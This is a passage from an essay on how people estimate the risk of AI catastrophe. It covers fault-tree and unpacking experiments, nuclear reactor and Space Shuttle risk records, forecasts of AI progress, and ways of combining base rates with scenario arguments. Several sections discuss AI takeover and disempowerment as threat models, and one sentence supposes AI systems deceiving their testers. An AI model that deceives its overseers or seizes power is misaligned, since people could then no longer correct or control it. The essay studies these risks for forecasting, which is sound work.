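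If people fully allowed for the missing branches, they would add those branches' share to "all other problems." The 93 people who saw the full tree attributed 39% of failures to starting, ignition and mischief, and 7.8% to "all other problems." People who saw the tree without those branches should therefore have attributed 46.8% to "all other problems," but they attributed only 14%.

| Who answered | Branches removed | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" should be | "Other" as estimated |
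|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Laypeople | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

People gave the rest of the missing branches' share to the branches they could still see. For example, laypeople raised the battery's share from 26% to 43% when the starting, ignition and mischief branches were missing.

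Experience apparently helped the mechanics, who had about 15 years of it on average. They moved about 15 of the 38 percentage points that should have gone to the residual category, or 41%, while laypeople with the same tree moved 6 of 39, or 16%. Slovic and colleagues' conclusion that the mechanics were almost as insensitive as the laypeople therefore seems a little harsh, though only 29 mechanics took part, 13 with the full tree and 16 with the pruned one. The mechanics still moved less than half of what they should have to the unlisted causes, even though they repaired such failures themselves.

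The shares labelled "should be" come from other participants' answers, not from records of breakdowns. The experiment therefore shows that people's estimates depended on which tree they saw, but it can't show which group was more accurate.

In a follow-up study, people who saw a tree with missing branches also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start than people who saw the full tree. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people gave a problem more weight when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one, while adding detail inside the branches made little difference. Splitting "misuse" into biological and cyber attacks but leaving "loss of control" as one branch could therefore make misuse look more important.

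Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people neglect the residual category. Causes absent from the diagram may not come to mind (availability). People may be unsure what the branches cover, so someone who thinks of a faulty starter motor might count it under the battery (ambiguity). People may also assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and separately observed which causes people could come up with.

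An AI fault tree would need a different remedy for each explanation. If availability is the problem, forecasters should try to think of more routes to catastrophe before they estimate the probability of "other". If the categories are ambiguous, they need clearer definitions, since a gradual loss of human influence could go under "loss of control" or "other". If people trust the tree too much, it would help to ask them what its author might have missed.

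Underestimating the residual category can make the total much too low. Suppose a forecaster's listed pathways have a combined probability of 4%. If they account for 86% of the danger, the share laypeople gave the visible branches of the first pruned tree, the total is 4% ÷ 0.86 = 4.7%. If they account for only 53%, the share those branches should have had, the total is 7.5%. Carlsmith added "a percentage point or two" to his 5% for catastrophes that don't fit all his premises. The car experiment suggests that such allowances are often too small, but his could still be right, because nobody knows how much of the danger his premises cover.

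### When more detail lowers the estimate

Tversky and Koehler expected that unpacking an event would raise its judged probability or leave it unchanged. Later experiments found many cases in which unpacking lowered it.

Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, asked 162 British and American students about events such as whether Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, hates some types of pets. Some students read only that question. Others read that she "hates tarantulas or some other types of pets", and others that she "hates horses or some other types of pets". It is easy to believe that a child hates tarantulas and hard to believe that Sarah hates horses. Across the questions, the average estimates were:

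- No example: 56.2%
- A likely example, such as tarantulas: 57.3%
- An unlikely example, such as horses: 44.6%

All three versions describe the same event, since a child who hates horses already hates some type of pet, but the unlikely example lowered the average by almost 12 percentage points. Two other groups studied a list of words that included either the likely or the unlikely example before answering the plain question, and their averages stayed at about 55%. An example apparently changed the estimate only when it was part of the event people were judging.

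Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found that naming typical examples of a category had no effect on its estimated probability, while naming atypical ones lowered it. They attribute this to people interpreting categories narrowly. Someone who reads "a disease" already thinks of common, deadly ones, so naming those adds nothing, but naming rarer ones can make the reader think of those instead. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, give an example from this research, in which people thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less probable than death from "a disease". An atypical example can also raise the estimate if it seems more likely than the ones it replaces.

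Estimates also depend on how varied the examples are. In four experiments with 1,115 participants, *Diversity Effects* compared lists of similar examples with lists of varied ones. One question asked whether an Italian businessman would travel to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city" in the next month, and another version named Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki. Overall, varied examples produced higher estimates, possibly because they made people think of more of Europe. In the pilot experiment, people who saw no examples gave estimates in between. By analogy, three versions of a robot uprising might raise someone's estimate of AI catastrophe less than a takeover, a pandemic and a failed power grid, though nobody has shown this for AI.

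Laura Macchi, Daniel Osherson and David Krantz reported a different problem for support theory in 1999. Under the formula, the judged probabilities of a hypothesis and its opposite must add up to 100%. They asked some people how likely it was that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than petrol, and asked others how likely the reverse was. The average answers added up to less than 100%. People who know little about either liquid may judge whichever claim they read unlikely because they have weak evidence for it, without noticing that their evidence for the opposite claim is just as weak. Idson, Krantz and colleagues later found totals both above and below 100% in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. People also know little about superintelligent AI, so a survey that asks only for the chance of catastrophe might imply a different risk from one that asks for the chance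 of avoiding it.

Detail can also make an event harder to picture. *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) reports six studies in which unpacking an event, or listing the possibilities it includes, often made it seem less likely, especially when people already had those possibilities in mind. A longer description makes a simple event feel complicated, and people treat that feeling as a sign that the event is improbable. For example, rolling "a two, a four or a six" takes more effort to picture than rolling "an even number", but the list doesn't remind people of any outcome they had overlooked.

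Giving a probability for each scenario can also make people judge the overall outcome less likely. In *The Unlikelihood Effect* (2022), Uma Karmarkar and Daniella Kupor told people the probabilities of the separate pathways to an outcome, each smaller than the total. Seeing these smaller numbers made the outcome seem less likely, even when people also knew its total probability. Mentioning an additional unlikely pathway could make the risk seem lower even though it raised the actual risk. So a reader who sees an overall risk of 10% split into ten pathways of about 1% each may be less worried than one who sees only the 10%.

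Taken together, the experiments suggest roughly these effects:

| What the description adds | Usual effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| A plausible cause that people had not thought of | Raises it |
| Parts that people estimate separately and then add up | Raises it, often by a lot |
| Typical examples that people had in mind already | Little or no change |
| Atypical examples that seem unlikely | Lowers it |
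| Atypical examples that seem more likely than the usual ones | Raises it |
| Obvious details that make a simple event complicated | Lowers it |
| A small probability for each pathway | Lowers the impression of the total |

### Political experts and search planners

Most of these participants were students or members of the public, who had no reason to think hard about the questions. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock described longer exercises he ran with people who studied their subject for a living. Specialists on Canada, for instance, estimated the chances of several possible futures, including Quebec leaving the country. They then worked through detailed scenarios of how these futures could come about and estimated the chances again.

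After the exercise, the experts' probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to well over 100%. They had found reasons to think each scenario more likely without lowering the probabilities of the others. The exercise also tended to make their forecasts less accurate, because it drew attention to dramatic changes that mostly didn't happen.

The effect was strongest among the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many different ideas, and weaker among hedgehogs, who explain most events with one big theory. Foxes were usually the better forecasters, but Tetlock thought their open-mindedness worked against them here because they could see how almost any scenario might come true. A hedgehog who was sure that Quebec would stay in Canada could dismiss the alternatives quickly. Giving thoughtful, open-minded people more scenarios to consider may therefore not improve their estimates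 of AI risk.

Hill's study of search planners more closely matches the problem of the residual category. When a hunter goes missing, planners draw a search area on a map, divide it into segments, and assign a probability to each segment and to the "rest of the world", meaning everywhere outside the area. According to Hill, long delays in finding someone most often occur because the person has left the search area and the planners were slow to look beyond it.

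Hill gave 32 men experienced in search planning a fictional case of a missing deer hunter. They first estimated the chance that he was inside the search area and the chance that he had left it. Half then rated five segments of the area one by one, while the others rated five ways he could have got out, such as along a trail or past a boundary marked only with tape. Finally, everyone repeated their original estimates.

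| Chance that the hunter had left the area | First estimate | After the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Planners who rated segments inside the area | 16% | 14% |
| Planners who rated ways out of it | 19% | 22% |

The two groups' estimates moved in opposite directions, as support theory predicts, but not by much. Only 11 of the 32 planners raised their estimate for the possibility they had just examined. Eight of those 11 were among the 16 more experienced planners, so experience did not obviously prevent this, although the difference between experience levels was not statistically significant.

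The ratings for the separate routes were much further off. Planners who considered the five ways out had given the hunter a 19% chance of having left, but their figures for the five routes added up to 72% on average. When they went back to the overall question, they said 22%. Similarly, a forecaster who adds up the probabilities of separate AI pathways gets a much higher figure than one who reads about the pathways and then estimates the overall probability.

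The hunter was fictional, so nobody can say which figure was more accurate. Hill suggests that planners might first consider how the person could have left the search area, or that half the team could list routes out while the other half rates the segments. He also warns that planners who focus too much on the outside could abandon the right area too early, since search teams often miss people on their first pass.

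### How far this applies to AI

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to packed and unpacked descriptions of AI catastrophe or human extinction and compared their estimates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* provides the closest evidence, an inconsistency in which the median rose from 5% to 10% when the question specified human inability to control AI as the cause. As in the Istanbul study, the version with a cause received the higher estimate.

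This looks like the conjunction fallacy, but the survey wasn't a clean test of it. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. Some respondents may also have taken the word "inability" to mean that control had already been lost, and estimated only the probability of what would follow.

AI forecasters are probably open to these effects too. Analysts, mechanics, physicians, political experts and search planners all gave answers that depended on the description, and most of them knew their subject better than anyone can know the effects of superintelligent AI. A mechanic has seen hundreds of cars that wouldn't start, but someone estimating the chance of an AI takeover has no such experience and must rely even more on whatever the description brings to mind.

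The factor of three in the Istanbul question and the 33 percentage points missing from the car tree are specific to those questions, and nobody should use them to adjust an estimate of AI risk. Even the direction of the effect could vary with the audience. A list that includes engineered pandemics and cyberattacks would probably raise the estimate of a reader who associates AI danger only with killer robots, because those possibilities are new to them. A safety researcher has thought about those routes for years, so the same list might have no effect, or might lower the estimate by making the danger sound complicated.

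We also can't tell from the experiments whether published estimates are too high or too low. When a person's estimates for the parts exceed the estimate for the whole, the parts may be inflated, or the person may have forgotten some of them when judging the whole. The evidence therefore fits both a sceptic's claim that detailed stories have frightened people into high estimates and a pessimist's claim that low estimates come from people who never considered how many routes to catastrophe there are. Neither can use it to dismiss the other's estimate.

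Forecasters can at least check their estimates for consistency. Suppose someone rates the chance of a catastrophe from loss of control at 8%, from misuse at 5% and from anything else at 4%, counting each catastrophe under one cause only, and separately puts the chance of no catastrophe at 95%. These estimates add up to 112%. Dividing each by 1.12 gives a 15% chance of catastrophe and an 85% chance of avoiding it. Some search-planning software makes a similar correction, but Hill points out that it can't undo the inflation caused by dividing only one side into scenarios. If this forecaster had also divided "no catastrophe" into several scenarios, their probabilities might have added up to 123%, bringing the original total to 140%. The same correction would then have given a 17 ÷ 140 = 12% chance of catastrophe.

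## How the two methods have performed

Comparing forecasts with what happened afterwards tests their accuracy, which the experiments on descriptions can't do. Nobody can make that comparison for AI catastrophe, but it is possible for other forecasts. Engineers have used scenarios to estimate the risk of reactor meltdowns and spacecraft losses since the 1960s. Planners have used base rates to predict the cost of railways, and several groups of forecasters have predicted AI progress.

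### Nuclear reactors

The best-known fault-tree calculation is in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which took 60 people three years. They traced thousands of possible accident sequences, using data on how often parts and operators fail, and estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. At that rate, 100 reactors would have an average of about one meltdown every 200 years.

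A forecaster could have made a top-down estimate at the time. American reactors of this kind had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year) without a meltdown. If each reactor-year is a separate case, the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior gives 0.5/201, or about 1 in 400, which is 50 times the study's figure.

Experience since then falls between the two. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju 2014) counts eight commercial reactors in which a significant amount of fuel had melted by the end of 2012. Three were at Fukushima in Japan, two at Saint-Laurent in France, and one each at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, Chernobyl, and Greifswald in East Germany. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues 2016), a report for the NRC, gives other counts.

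| Accidents included | Number | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Number expected at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, with some experimental reactors (a 2011 count cited by Siu and colleagues) | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 | 0.7 |
| Worldwide, commercial reactors (Raju) | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 | 0.8 |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,500 | 0.8 |
| US water-cooled reactors (Siu and colleagues) | 1 | 3,840 | 1 in 3,800 | 0.2 |

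The observed rates are 5 to 15 times the study's estimate. They vary because there is no authoritative public record of accidents and the definition of an accident is unclear (*Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies*, 2014). For example, one of the Saint-Laurent accidents melted only 50 kg of fuel. Raju counts the three Fukushima reactors separately because each contributed operating years to the total. That makes sense for calculating a rate, but one tsunami disabled all three, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence against the study.

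If the true rate had been 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year everywhere, the chance of six or more independent accidents in 15,247 reactor-years would have been about 1 in 7,000. But the study covered only American water-cooled reactors. At the same rate, those reactors had a 17% chance of at least one accident in 3,840 reactor-years, so their one meltdown is weak evidence against the study's estimate. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) counted only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. It called the gap between prediction and experience worrying but warned that statistics on so few events are unreliable.

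Siu and colleagues object to worldwide counts in general, because these treat a Soviet reactor from the 1970s and a modern American one as interchangeable. The reference class problem thus arises even in a field with thousands of reactor-years of data. The rate of nuclear incidents also fell by roughly 70% after Chernobyl, according to Sornette and colleagues, although those that occurred were as likely as before to become extremely expensive. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) likewise found that accidents had become rarer since the 1970s but that a few enormous ones still accounted for most of the losses.

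Raju thinks the record is good enough to reject manufacturers' estimates for newer designs, which are about 1 in 1.4 million per year for one French reactor and 1 in 2 million for an American one. He reports that the estimates can be rejected even if safety has improved exponentially. The record is strong evidence against such figures for reactors in general, but weaker evidence against them for the new designs, because none of the eight accidents happened in one.

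### Where the reactor estimates went wrong

The team behind the 1975 study considered earthquakes, fires and floods but left them out of its total. Siu and colleagues note that it gave no figures for how much these added to the risk of a meltdown. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) doubted that fires and earthquakes were negligible, and thought the 1975 team had dealt inadequately with common-cause failures.

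General Electric had made a cruder version of that mistake in 1966. According to Raju, it assumed that each of three major subsystems would fail only once in 100 years, and multiplied those probabilities to get a one-in-a-million annual risk of catastrophic failure. Raju illustrates the problem with Fukushima, where the tsunami knocked out 12 of the plant's 13 backup generators at once. If each generator had an independent 10% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of exactly 12 failing would be about 1 in 100 billion.

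The estimates for individual parts have held up much better. Siu and colleagues report that the failure rates used in later American studies were generally consistent with operating records, and that experts had overestimated how often accidents would begin. Lewis and colleagues found other pessimistic assumptions in the 1975 study, such as leaving out operators' ability to improvise, which they had shown during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Because the study had errors in both directions, the reviewers couldn't tell whether 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low, but they were certain that the stated margin of error was too narrow.

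The NRC accepted their criticisms. Two months later, in March 1979, the reactor at Three Mile Island melted down. *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the NRC, recounts that the 1975 team had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as important routes to a meltdown, and that both played a part in this one. The tree therefore included the branch that led to the one American meltdown, and anyone using it to decide what to fix could have ignored the disputed total.

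More recent assessments of American reactors do include fires, floods and earthquakes, and they again average about 1 in 20,000. Siu and colleagues call the match largely a coincidence. Comparable studies in the mid-1990s gave about 1 in 10,000, and the estimates have since fallen because both the plants and the models have improved.

### The Space Shuttle

NASA's Space Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and two of those flights killed everyone aboard, a rate of about 1 in 68. Challenger broke apart on the 25th flight, in January 1986, and Columbia on the 113th, in 2003. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle had ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers.

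If the risk of losing a Shuttle had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, NASA could have launched one every day for 270 years and expected to lose only one. The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million. With the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 per flight, that chance would have been 39%.

The managers' figure didn't come from a fault tree. NASA had tried probabilistic risk assessment in its early years, but according to Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), the results showed only a small chance of mission success. One calculation for the Apollo programme reportedly gave less than a 5% chance of landing people on the Moon and bringing them home, and six of the seven attempts then succeeded. NASA turned to listing possible failures without giving them probabilities. Scenario enumeration had greatly overestimated the risk, and the managers later underestimated it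 even more severely.

Both accidents came from hazards that people knew about but had given far too low a probability, partly because earlier flights had survived them. Hot gas escaped through a joint in one of Challenger's booster rockets. NASA had already listed that joint as a part whose failure could destroy the vehicle, and engineers at the company that made the booster had argued the night before against launching in such cold weather. Columbia broke up because a piece of insulating foam had punched a hole in its wing during launch. Foam had hit Shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem.

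NASA's managers would have estimated the Shuttle's risk more accurately from a base rate. Feynman reported that a range safety officer had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 launches of solid-fuel rockets, or 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, and that special care could bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100. Each Shuttle used two boosters, so even 1 in 100 per booster meant a 1 in 50 risk per flight from the boosters alone. Of the 270 boosters that flew, one caused a disaster, whereas a rate of 1 in 100 implies about three. The managers' estimate was too low by a factor of more than 1,000.

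After Challenger, NASA began using probabilistic risk assessment again. Estimates made in the late 1980s and 1990s put the chance of losing a Shuttle between roughly 1 in 80 and 1 in 250 per flight, and by the end of the programme the figure was about 1 in 90. These estimates match the record of two losses in 135 flights far better, though the analysts already knew about one or both accidents. The record can't show which estimate was best, because it is consistent with any constant risk between about 1 in 550 and 1 in 19.

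NASA's analysts later estimated that the risk of a loss in the first years had been about 1 in 10 per flight, which would have given only a 7% chance of completing 25 flights without one. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013) found that the risk had changed in steps instead of falling smoothly, and had sometimes risen when NASA gave up safety margin for better performance. So even the frequency of 1 in 68 is an average over very different risks. A forecaster who extrapolated from the 24 successful flights before Challenger would have had no sign of how high the risk was.

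### Railways, tunnels and textbooks

The best evidence for base rates comes from project planning. In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team writing a school textbook, and everyone on the team estimated that it would take another 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked a curriculum expert on the team how similar teams had done. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years, although his own estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's. The book took eight more years. Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take the planning fallacy, and recommended starting from the outcomes of similar projects.

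Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, showed how common the problem is. In 2002 he and two colleagues compared the forecast and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels and 20% for roads. Flyvbjerg then developed a forecasting method based on such records. The planner finds comparable projects, checks how far their costs overran and adds enough to the budget to reduce the risk of another overrun to an acceptable level.

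For British rail projects, adding 40% to the estimated cost left about an even chance of an overrun, and adding 57% left a 20% chance. In 2004, consultants applied these figures to a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated £255 million, or £320 million with an allowance for surprises. The base-rate estimate, which added 57% to the £255 million, was £400 million. The city eventually spent £776 million on a shorter line, so the base-rate estimate was closer than the promoters' but still only about half the actual cost.

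One tram line is too little evidence to show whether reference-class forecasting works in general. In 2016, Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke tested it on a set of real projects against standard techniques, including computer simulations built up from each project's separate tasks. Reference-class forecasting, the top-down method, was the most accurate for both cost and time. This is about as direct a comparison between top-down and step-by-step estimates as anyone has made.

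Base rates did better under conditions that don't hold for AI. Hundreds of railways have been finished, they resemble one another, and an overrun is easy to measure. Flyvbjerg also argues that promoters often give low figures deliberately to get their projects approved. Part of the advantage of base rates may therefore come from correcting for dishonesty, and that part is weak evidence that they would beat a sincere attempt to work through the steps.

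### Forecasts of AI progress

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. By mid-2025, 38 of them had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the average probability each group had given to the AI progress that actually happened:

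| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One underlying surprise, faster progress in language models, could explain all four failures, so they aren't independent. Across all 38 questions in the tournament, superforecasters and the other group were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than members of the public.

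Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters also came closer than experts on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected less progress than experts did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate than the experts' on climate technology but less accurate on AI.

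More recent forecasts show the same pattern for AI. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

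The experts' errors could also be very large. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated, computer-checked solution to one such problem. Todd had given only a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

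*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, came closer on speed. It describes month by month how AI might become superintelligent within a few years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write it, graded it in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace it described, which they later revised to about 75%. The scenario was too cautious about revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when by Todd's account Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion. This record supports taking detailed scenarios seriously, though it comes from one scenario by people who were already unusually confident in fast progress, and the scenario's most dramatic predictions are for dates that haven't arrived.

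### Can base rates take the blame?

We can only partly judge base rates from these forecasts. Neither the tournament summary nor Todd's article measured how much each forecaster relied on base rates, so we can't compare those who used them with those who didn't. Superforecasters are known for starting from base rates, but they also knew less about AI than the experts did. The public expected similarly slow progress, and most of them probably hadn't looked up a reference class.

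Todd's account of his own mistakes is more informative. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new one. His error in base-rate reasoning was to give too much weight to the older years, which were a larger sample but less relevant. Extending the recent trend would have given better forecasts.

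The tournament also gives some support to simple extrapolation. Individual forecasters didn't beat a rule that nothing would change or one that the current trend would continue. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat the trend rule. These results cover all 38 questions, many of them about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen, so they don't show that either rule worked for AI.

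Todd's other mistake, unrelated to reference classes, was to underestimate how much progress a small rise in a low benchmark score represents. As scores climb on a typical benchmark, a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, because both double the score. Todd treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

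### From capabilities to catastrophe

A forecaster who was wrong about benchmarks could still be right about catastrophe, because most of the disagreement is about what happens after powerful AI exists. The superforecasters who worked through Carlsmith's premises in 2023 assigned 80% to feasibility and 90% to incentives. Raising both to 100% would multiply their overall estimate by 1 ÷ (0.8 × 0.9), or about 1.4, taking it from 1% to about 1.4%. Replacing their 5% for disempowerment with Carlsmith's 40% would multiply the estimate by eight, and results on a mathematics benchmark don't show which of those two figures is better.

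Faster progress leaves people less time to prepare for the later steps, but AI's effects on the world can lag well behind its capabilities. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large change in GDP or employment by now. A catastrophe would require AI to affect the world on a huge scale, so this correct forecast is at least as relevant as the failures on benchmarks, though an AI system that seized power wouldn't have to wait for businesses to adopt it.

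The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved short-term questions with their estimates of existential risk by 2100, including risk from AI. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So far, there is no clear difference in accuracy between participants who were more worried about existential risk and those who were less worried, although with so few questions the comparison could have missed a modest relationship.

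## How published estimates combine the two methods

Most forecasters know both the base-rate argument, which is based on past technologies and the failure of most predictions of doom, and scenario arguments such as Carlsmith's about how an AI system might seize power. To get a single estimate, they need a rule for combining the two, and the choice of rule can change the result severalfold.

### Updating a base rate

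A forecaster can treat the base rate as a starting belief and the details of AI as evidence. Bayes' theorem then gives the new belief, and it is simplest in odds:

new odds = old odds × (how much likelier the evidence is if catastrophe is coming)

A base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. If the forecaster then learns something ten times as likely in futures that end in catastrophe as in those that don't, the odds become 10 to 99, a probability of 10/109, or 9.2%. Counting futures gives the same result. Out of 1,000 futures, 10 end in catastrophe and 990 don't. If the evidence appears in all 10 of the catastrophic futures and in 99 of the others, then 10 of the 109 futures with that evidence end in catastrophe.

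Raising the ratio from 3 to 100 raises the answer from 2.9% to 50%. Nobody can measure the ratio for AI. We would expect some systems to deceive their testers if AI will one day escape human control, but we would also expect this if companies are going to find such behaviour early and fix it, so the ratio might be closer to 2 than to 10.

Forecasters who combine the two methods can easily count the same evidence twice. A forecaster who starts at 1%, reads about one failed test in a company report and again in a newspaper, and multiplies the odds by ten each time gets 50% instead of 9%. Double counting is harder to notice when the evidence was also used to choose the reference class. If a forecaster compared AI to a newly arrived species because AI can plan and solve unfamiliar problems, the base rate already reflects those abilities, and updating on them again would count them twice.

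### Trusting an argument only partly

Another rule starts from the scenario. Suppose a scenario model gives 5%, the forecaster is 70% sure that the model is sound, and thinks the risk is 0.5% if it isn't. By the law of total probability, the estimate is

0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 0.5% = 3.65%

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out this reasoning in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), mainly for calculations that give tiny risks, such as the risk from a particle collider. To use invented figures, suppose physicists calculate a risk of one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument contains a serious mistake. If it does, the risk of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times what they calculated. Doubt about an argument raises a very low estimate like this one, but it lowers the fairly high estimate in the AI example.

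The 0.5% in that example is the risk if the model is wrong, not simply a base rate, and a model can be wrong because it left out half the ways to fail. If the forecaster puts that risk at 15%, the total rises to 8%, so distrusting a scenario doesn't necessarily lower the estimate.

Carlsmith let general "outside view" doubts lower his estimates for the premises instead of weighting those doubts separately. This is reasonable, but readers may mistakenly discount his result again for the same doubts. For example, suppose his premises would have multiplied to 7% without the doubts, and the doubts amounted to 70% trust in the argument, with a 0.5% risk otherwise. Applying them once gives about 5%. A reader who applies them again to the published 5% gets 3.65%.

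### Pooling two answers

The simplest approach is to average the two estimates. If a top-down estimate is 0.5% and a scenario estimate is 20%, the arithmetic mean is 10.3%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 3.4%. As with reference classes, the arithmetic mean suits estimates that rest on rival assumptions, and the geometric mean is easier to defend for combining different people's forecasts.

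Neither average accounts for what the estimates have in common. Suppose two forecasters both start from a 1% base rate, and each finds evidence that multiplies the odds by ten, which raises their estimates to 9.2%. The right combined estimate is still 9.2% if they found the same evidence, but about 50% if they found unrelated evidence, because the starting odds of 1 to 99 should then be multiplied by ten twice. Either average gives 9.2% in both cases. Multiplying their final odds together would be worse, since that counts the base rate twice and gives about 1%. We can pool estimates properly only if we know which parts they share, and published estimates rarely include that information.

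*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposes using two measures, called belief and plausibility, instead of one number. It argues that ignorance matters more than randomness in AI risk. Its example is a die with a star on one side, three sides you can't see and two sides you know have no star. Your belief that a star will come up is 1/6, because you know one side has a star. The plausibility is 4/6, because four sides could have one.

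Dung sets lower and upper limits on AI risk by listing routes to destruction and routes to survival. With limits of 5% and 40%, a safety rule that makes sense at any risk above 3% is worth adopting wherever the risk falls between them. A rule that makes sense only if the risk is at least 20% remains in dispute, and someone still has to judge where in that range the risk lies.

### Ord's 1 in 10

The best-known published estimate is in Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 6 from all causes together.

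Ord used different methods for different causes. For asteroids, volcanoes and other natural hazards, he relied on the long record of human survival and put their total risk at 1 in 10,000. AI has no such record, so he estimated its risk in two steps. He started from a survey in which AI experts gave about an even chance that AI would outperform people at almost every task within the century, then used his own judgement of how hard it would be to keep such systems under control. His total of 1 in 10 for AI implies roughly a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe if such systems arrive.

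Ord warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. For AI, that gives a range of about 3% to 30%, which includes Carlsmith's original estimate of 5% and his later one of more than 10%.

### One model for both kinds of argument

In 2023 the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project tried to combine both methods in a single calculation. Users enter their own probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises or use those of his reviewers. They separately estimate the risk implied by some more general considerations, then choose how much weight to give each estimate.

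One of these five considerations, the comparison with a new intelligent species, points towards danger. The others are the poor record of past predictions of catastrophe, the mixed record of futurists in general, the fact that new technologies often change the world less than people expect, and how surprising it would be to live in the most important century in history. The modellers also give a reply to the last consideration, which is that today's economic growth is too fast to continue for more than a few thousand years, so this period is unusual anyway.

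If Carlsmith's premises gave 9% and the general considerations gave 1% (invented figures), weighting the premises three times as heavily would produce 7%, and weighting the two equally would produce 5%. People who discussed the model at a later workshop recommended equal weights, which would give the general considerations more weight than the model's default settings did.

The arithmetic is the same as in the example of 70% trust, and so is the risk of double counting. The comparison with a new species relies on the idea that intelligence brings power, which is also central to Carlsmith's argument. Someone who finds that idea convincing will enter high numbers in both estimates, and the agreement between them will look like independent confirmation. Reassuring ideas can be counted twice too. The modellers point out that predictions of disaster often fail because people hear the warning and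 act on it. A user who has already lowered the probability of disempowerment for that reason shouldn't also lower the general estimate for the same reason.

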